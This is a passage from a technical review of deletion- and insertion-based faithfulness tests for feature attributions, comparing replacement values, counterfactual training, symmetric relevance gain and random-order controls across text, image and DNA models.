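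Even without a leak, ROAR tests a different model from the one that the attribution explains. If each bound sequence contains two motifs and the original classifier uses only the first, a correct attribution highlights the first. When ROAR removes that motif and retrains, the new classifier learns to use the second, and accuracy hardly changes. ROAR measures how much information about the class is found only in the highlighted positions. This is useful for studying a dataset, but it can't show which of two redundant clues a particular model used.

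### Training once with random gaps

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed training models on inputs with missing parts from the start, so that researchers can test the same model that makes the predictions.

Hase and colleagues first dispute part of the usual case against unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues had argued that when the output falls, one cannot tell whether the cause is lost information or an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is not ambiguous for a single trained model, because the researcher replaced some words and that changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar, they argue, means asking about another model with different training.

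Their own objection is that the response to an unfamiliar input depends on things that should not affect an explanation. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with MASK. Every explanation depends on the classifier's output for MASK. Since the training data never included MASK, that output depends heavily on the random starting weights and on design choices. Two classifiers that learned the same things about words could therefore have quite different explanations.

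Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words:

- blocking attention to the word
- replacing it with MASK
- cutting it out
- replacing its vector with zeros
- averaging over BERT's or RoBERTa's predictions

They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers for each of two tasks. Because every replacement method was tested with the same share of tokens missing, they treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the input was less familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with MASK. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with MASK. For RoBERTa, it was up to 4.7 points lower when tokens were cut out than when attention to them was blocked.

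Averaging over predicted words was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, which is surprising because it was the only method designed to produce natural text. However, the comparison wasn't quite equal. According to the paper's supplement, the other four methods used a majority vote over ten random choices of missing words, which usually improves accuracy, while this method used only one choice because the predictions took so long to compute. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. With 80% of a review missing, the predictor may write a fluent review with the wrong opinion, which would lower accuracy without looking strange to the classifier.

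Their remedy, which they call counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tried. Because the gaps are random, their shape doesn't depend on the class, so the leak that affects ROAR cannot arise in this way.

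Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was about 1.5 points, and accuracy rose slightly on one dataset.

Training with gaps also changed explanation scores. For each input, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence most. On one question-answering dataset, the average drop was 55.8 points for normal classifiers and 31.6 for those trained with gaps. The researchers take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had made large drops too easy to find. That is probably part of the reason, but a classifier trained on fragments also learns to classify with fewer words, so it may depend less on any particular ones. The 24-point difference therefore doesn't measure the substitution effect alone.

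### When the trained model can stand in for the deployed one

In an ideal case, fill-ins and training with gaps lead to the same number. If the classifier's outputs are the true class probabilities and the predictor's fill-ins have the right frequencies, then

Σ p(w | rest) × P(class | w, rest) = P(class | rest)

The left side is the average over fill-ins, and the right side is what a classifier learns when it must predict the class with the word missing. Training with gaps therefore estimates m(S) from a single run, without a predictor. It has the same weakness with predictable words, because a classifier that can infer "hot" from "air balloons" loses no information when "hot" is missing.

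The two methods can differ for real classifiers, which are not ideal. Averaging over fill-ins still uses the original classifier, mistakes included, while a second classifier trained on the labels may make different mistakes. Suppose the deployed classifier recognises promoters by their share of G and C and ignores the TATA box. Replacing a TATA box with fill-ins that preserve this share would correctly show no drop in the classifier's output. A newly trained classifier might have learned to use the box, and its output would then fall when the box is missing.

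The safest solution is to deploy the model that was trained with missing inputs, so that the test needs no stand-in for it. *Faithfulness-measurable masked language models* (2024) proposes including masked inputs in fine-tuning, then running a statistical test on the model's internal activations to check that masked inputs are in distribution.

If the deployed model can't be changed, a researcher can train a stand-in on its outputs instead of the true labels. The stand-in receives an input with gaps and predicts the deployed model's output on the complete input. With a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the deployed model's average output over all the contents that could fill the gaps, which is m(S) again. The stand-in should at least reproduce the deployed model's outputs on complete inputs, but this isn't sufficient, since two models can agree on every complete input and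 still respond differently to gaps.

Hase and colleagues similarly warn that scores from EVAL-X, an earlier method that trains a separate model to evaluate explanations, may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. F-Fidelity, a more recent method, fine-tunes a copy of the original model on inputs with random gaps. During the test, it removes only a random subset of the positions that an attribution ranks highest, so that no input has more gaps than those used in fine-tuning. This keeps the test inputs similar to the fine-tuning inputs, but the copy may still differ from the original.

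The gaps in training should also resemble those in the test. Random gaps are scattered, while a good attribution for DNA often marks several adjacent letters. If training replaces a random 20% of the letters in a 250-letter sequence with N's, a particular stretch of six letters becomes all N's with probability 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. With 245 possible positions, the expected number of such stretches is 0.016 per sequence, so fully masked motifs would be rare in training. Masking random blocks as well as single letters would fix this.

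Another check is to score a sequence made entirely of N's. Such a sequence contains no information about the class, so a model trained with gaps of every size should output the share of positive examples in its training data. If half the sequences are positive, the curve should end near 0.5. By that standard, Han and Kim's all-N score of 0.596 for CTCF is less strange than their score of 0.032 for MAX.

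## Effects on the ranking of explanation methods, and controls

Researchers mostly use deletion scores to choose between attribution methods, so a replacement that lowered every score equally would do little harm. On the film reviews, however, input marginalization ranked first or last depending on how the test removed words. Experiments on photographs show such reversals on a larger scale.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They used over 2,000 images and 11 replacement values. Two of the values are random noise, and five are a single colour: zero, a random colour, the dataset mean, the dataset median or the image mean. Two more come from shuffling the pixels, either locally or across the whole image, and the last two come from scrambling the image's spatial frequencies.

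In the deletion test, the ranking of explanation methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could make a favourite method rank higher by choosing a replacement that suits it. The ranking was much more stable in the insertion test, which puts important pixels back into a fully replaced image. On ViT, a transformer for images, the deletion ranking was just as unstable as on ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was slightly less stable.

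Picard and colleagues nevertheless distrust the insertion ranking. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were very unfamiliar to the model, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from a few early steps with fairly normal images. They argue that the highest insertion score goes to whichever method gets past the unfamiliar images in the fewest steps. If so, the ranking could stay the same under every replacement without reflecting faithfulness.

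The concern is reasonable, but the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The area under a curve comes mostly from the steps where the model's output is high. In a deletion test, those steps come at the start, when the image is nearly intact. In a good insertion curve, the output rises early and stays high across many heavily altered images. The contrast between the tests is therefore partly due to the shapes of their curves. A ranking depends on where the curves of two methods differ, and in the deletion test they may also differ on unfamiliar images.

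### Two features whose order reverses

The instability doesn't require a deep network. Picard and colleagues derive it for a linear model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In a linear model, setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. Each drop lasts for the rest of the deletion curve, so the area under it is smallest when the largest drops come first. Gradient × input gives each feature exactly the score wᵢxᵢ, so it produces the best possible order. Integrated gradients, occlusion with zeros and RISE rank the features the same way.

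If the test instead adds random noise to each value, the output changes by wᵢ times the noise, whatever xᵢ was, so the best order depends only on the weights. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the plain gradient, often called saliency, produces the best order.

The published proof has a sign error. It uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the largest area instead of the smallest. The result holds if the noise is negative on average.

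For example, let the features have values 0.8 and 0.2, weights 5 and 10, and b = 0, so that the output is 4 + 2 = 6. Gradient × input ranks the first feature higher (4 against 2), and the plain gradient ranks the second higher (10 against 5). The table gives the average output after zero, one and two deletions:

| Treatment of a deleted feature | First feature deleted first | Second feature deleted first | Smaller area |
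|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 6, 2, 0 | 6, 4, 0 | First feature first |
| Noise from −1 to 0 added | 6, 3.5, −1.5 | 6, 1, −1.5 | Second feature first |
| Noise from 0 to 1 added | 6, 8.5, 13.5 | 6, 11, 13.5 | First feature first |
| Replaced by noise from 0 to 1 | 6, 4.5, 7.5 | 6, 9, 7.5 | First feature first |

The last row matters because the ResNet50 experiment replaced pixels with noise, a case the theorem about added noise doesn't cover. The average loss is then wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), so the best attribution would be gradient × (input − 0.5), which is neither of the two candidates.

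Both attributions are correct about the model. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, and gradient × input measures how much the feature contributes to the output. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that deletion tests suit only attributions meant to measure contributions.

For an additive model of one-hot DNA, gradient × input scores each position by the weight of the letter present. This gives the right ranking for a deletion test that replaces letters with all-zero vectors, but not for one that replaces them with their complements.

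### Removing information without producing strange images

Picard and colleagues propose two measures for choosing a replacement. The first is how far the model's class scores fall as the replacement covers more of the image, which they take as the amount of information removed. The second is unfamiliarity, the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. Existing replacements involved a trade-off, because those that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

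Fill-ins from a diffusion model have the same problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the diffusion model puts it back. They conclude that the replacement should depend on the classifier rather than the image, because a grey patch that looks empty to a person may be evidence for some class to the classifier.

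They therefore construct a separate replacement image for each model. They keep the amplitudes of its spatial frequencies at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, bringing the activations in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then depends almost entirely on its bias terms. By their two measures, this image offers a better compromise than existing replacements.

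Part of that success follows from how the image is constructed, because class scores have little to depend on when an image produces no activations. The result also applies to the complete replacement image, whereas a deletion test mixes pieces of it with the original photograph. A DNA version would have the same weakness, because even if someone found a real sequence that barely activates the model, a few of its letters could still complete a motif with their new neighbours. The two measures also don't show whether the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

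### Combining both orders of replacement

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a more consistent score rather than a better replacement value. They built 40 versions of the test from five replacements, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet50s. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most important patches were occluded first, and 23 when the least important were occluded first.

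In one comparison of three methods, when the most important patches were replaced first, integrated gradients ranked best with replacements from random training images and worst with replacements from a diffusion model. These two rankings swapped when the least important patches were replaced first.

Blücher and colleagues describe each version of the test by r, the model's average output as patches are removed in random order, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat a high r as a sign of a reliable replacement, because the model can still use what remains of the image. The choice of replacement affected r more than patch size, patch shape or model did. When r was low, removing patches in random order scored better than established attribution methods.

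A high r can also be misleading. The output may stay high because a diffusion model restored what the test removed, or because random DNA resembles a binding site, as it probably would for the MAX model.

The value of r also limits how well each order can separate the methods. If r is 0.1, a method can beat random order by at most 0.1 when the most important patches go first, but by up to 0.9 when the least important go first. If r is 0.9, the limits are reversed. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders in a score they call symmetric relevance gain:

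SRG = area with least important first − area with most important first

For the GATA example at the start, this is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. A random attribution scores zero on average.

With SRG, the 40 versions gave only seven different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The ranking is probably steadier because the deletion order with more room to separate the methods also contributes more to the sum. The term r also drops out of the formula, but this alone cannot explain the steadier ranking, because r is the same for every method within one version of the test.

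When r is low, most of the separation comes from the least-important-first curve. Blücher and colleagues consider the replacement unreliable in that case, so the ranking may be consistent but still incorrect.

Attributions still score higher on SRG when they use the same replacement as the test. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same kind of filling scored 0.47, against 0.40 for those computed with the mean colour. The advantage was modest, since even the mean-colour version outscored the next best method, which scored 0.35.

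When Picard and colleagues tried SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, the ranking again changed with the replacement. They attribute the difference to the earlier study not including replacements that remove a lot of information. Testing more methods also creates more chances for closely ranked ones to swap places, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the choice of replacement clearly still matters with SRG.

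### Choosing the settings to get a winner

If the ranking depends on the settings, someone can search for settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this with three methods: the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. On handwritten digits, the gradient scored best when uniform noise replaced the pixels, but LRP scored best when a blur replaced them.

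They then searched over three step sizes, three replacements and whether to normalise the attributions, 18 combinations of common choices. On a set of small chest X-rays, each method could win. Lower scores are better:

| Settings | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.3 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
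| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.4 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

On ImageNet, the gradient ranked first in all the settings that the search selected, though once by less than half a point out of 74. But it had the worst average rank over all the combinations, so it must have ranked behind another method in some of them. The search maximised a particular formula for the differences between scores, and it evidently did not select the settings in which another method ranked first.

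Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings. This makes it harder to favor a method by picking one convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. For example, two of their three replacements are noise and the third is blur, so noise has twice the weight of blur in the average.

The choice of output also matters. Wang and Wang show that measuring accuracy instead of the class score can penalise a correct attribution, even in a linear model. Suppose one pixel adds 3 to the scores of both the true class and its closest rival, while another adds 2 to the true class's score only. Deleting the first pixel lowers the true class's score more, but only deleting the second reduces its lead over the rival.

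### Training an attribution on the curves

An attribution method can also be trained to score well on the test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network called Ra-NEM to rank pixels so that the classifier stays confident when only the top-ranked ones remain. The number of remaining pixels varies at random during training, so the network learns to improve the whole curve. For each training image, the method fills the removed pixels with zeros, a blur or random noise, chosen at random.

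The main evaluation subtracted the deletion area, measured with zeros, from the insertion area, measured with a blur. Ra-NEM had the highest average score over four image classifiers, 0.494, although it came only fifth on one of them. Møller and colleagues also compared three methods on a single classifier with each replacement separately:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
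| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with a blur, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements. As with input marginalization, a high score partly reflects that the attribution method and the test remove inputs in similar ways. A replacement not used in training, such as a diffusion fill-in, would be a stronger test.

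### Normalising scores for each model

To make models comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the lowest and highest possible for that model and input:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An exact search is feasible only for very short texts, because even 12 tokens have 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising. This search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Models for one news dataset needed a beam 200 times as wide as the other models did.

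On the longer texts, normalising sometimes changed the order of the models a great deal. The rank correlation between the original and normalised results ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 for models, but from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods on a single model. For a single input, the formula cannot reorder attributions, because it applies the same subtraction and division to each. It can reorder them only in averages over several inputs, by changing how much each input counts.

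The formula cancels any substitution effect that depends only on how many tokens the test has replaced, because such an effect shifts the score, the lowest score and the highest score equally. An effect that depends on which tokens are replaced remains, because Edin and colleagues find the lowest and highest scores with the same mask token they use for the score itself. The highest score, which the formula treats as perfect, can then come from an order that places the mask tokens where they disturb the model most.

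Normalising also does not make different replacements equivalent. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues use its end-of-text marker instead. Even after normalisation, GPT-2 and BERT are still being compared on inputs with different replacement tokens.

### Fully replaced inputs and random order

No single score removes the dependence on the replacement value, so researchers need controls that reveal particular artefacts. The easiest is to run the model on an input made entirely of replacement values. When Picard and colleagues did this with eight replacements, ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for most of them. For DNA, the same check revealed artefacts from N's for CTCF and from random letters for MAX.

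Running the model on a fully replaced input checks only the end of the deletion curve. Motifs and tokens that combine replaced letters with original neighbours can occur only in partly replaced inputs, so this control misses their effects. It also misses any drop in the middle of the curve, where the output may fall far below its final value and then recover. If each letter is replaced by its complement, the fully replaced input is different for every sequence, so the check has to average over many sequences.

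Deleting positions in random order, with the same replacement, shows how much of the drop would occur without any useful ranking.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied a random-order control to images of semiconductor wafers. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, had a deletion area of 0.486, compared with 0.498 for random order, so its ranking was hardly better than chance. Rollout, which traces attention through a transformer, scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for random order.

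Random order has its own weakness, because it scatters the replacements. In Wang and Wang's tests on ImageNet, masking random pixels at first lowered the output faster than following Grad-CAM, which selects adjacent pixels. Masking random pixels within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM or fully random order, so both the location and the scattering of the pixels contributed to the drop.

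Scattering also matters for DNA, since scattered N's break up more tokens and scattered random letters can complete more new words. A fairer control would shift the attribution's scores along the sequence by a random distance, wrapping around at the end. This keeps nearly all the runs of adjacent letters together but moves them to the wrong place. It doesn't control for composition, because the new positions may contain fewer G's and C's.

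### Reversed order and repeated draws

Least-important-first deletion reveals a model that reacts strongly to any replacement, because its output falls even when supposedly irrelevant positions are replaced. An early fall can also mean that the attribution missed something, as with the redundant a's in Hao's counting network, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which is the cause.

A flat curve is ambiguous too. If random letters keep the MAX model's output high, any attribution, even a random one, may score very well under least-important-first deletion. An insertion test with the same replacement can't resolve this ambiguity, because it uses the same inputs in the opposite order.

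The spread over repeated draws shows whether a difference between two attributions could be due to chance in which random letters were drawn. It does not show errors that all the draws share, such as the one from common patterns like CANNTG. A fixed replacement gives the same result every time, so it has no spread even when it is biased.

Researchers should also report how much results vary across inputs and training runs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares attribution order with random order on 30 sales series and finds that the average gap differs significantly from zero, with p below 0.001 for deletion on every random seed. A significant gap shows only that the attribution order beats random order.

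On the wafer images, Grad-CAM's deletion area for another network, DenseNet, was 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for random order. But that area ranged from 0.514 to 0.544 over three training runs, a spread almost as large as the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Grad-CAM was no better than random order than that it was worse.

### Different substitutes and different tokenizers

Repeating the test with several replacement values shows whether the top-ranked method depends on the replacement. Agreement is most convincing when the replacements have different weaknesses. N's, random letters and complements each fail in a different way for DNA. Zeros and vectors of 0.25s are a less useful pair because neither represents a real letter, so both could distort the model's output in similar ways.

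Different substitutes can share a fault; none of these three, for example, preserves the original relations between neighbouring letters. When their results disagree, the comparison doesn't show which to trust, though another control may rule one out. For MAX, the score for fully random DNA is a good reason to give less weight to the result with random letters.

Comparing models with different tokenizers requires replacing the same number of DNA letters in each. If DNABERT-2's tokens average five letters, replacing 20 of them removes about 100 letters, while replacing 20 of HyenaDNA's tokens removes only 20. DNABERT-2's curve would then fall faster per token even if both models used the DNA in the same way. Normalising each model's score against its best and worst orders would not solve this, because those orders would still remove more letters per step for DNABERT-2.

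Kurth and colleagues matched the number of deleted letters, but this does not control how the letters are arranged. Deletions in DNABERT-2 remove blocks of about five letters, while deletions in a model with one token per letter may remove 100 scattered letters. Using a string of N's as the replacement instead of a single special token may also change the number of tokens, which can be checked by counting them before and after replacement. Deleting the same blocks of letters in both models would make the comparison fairer, but it would no longer test single letters.
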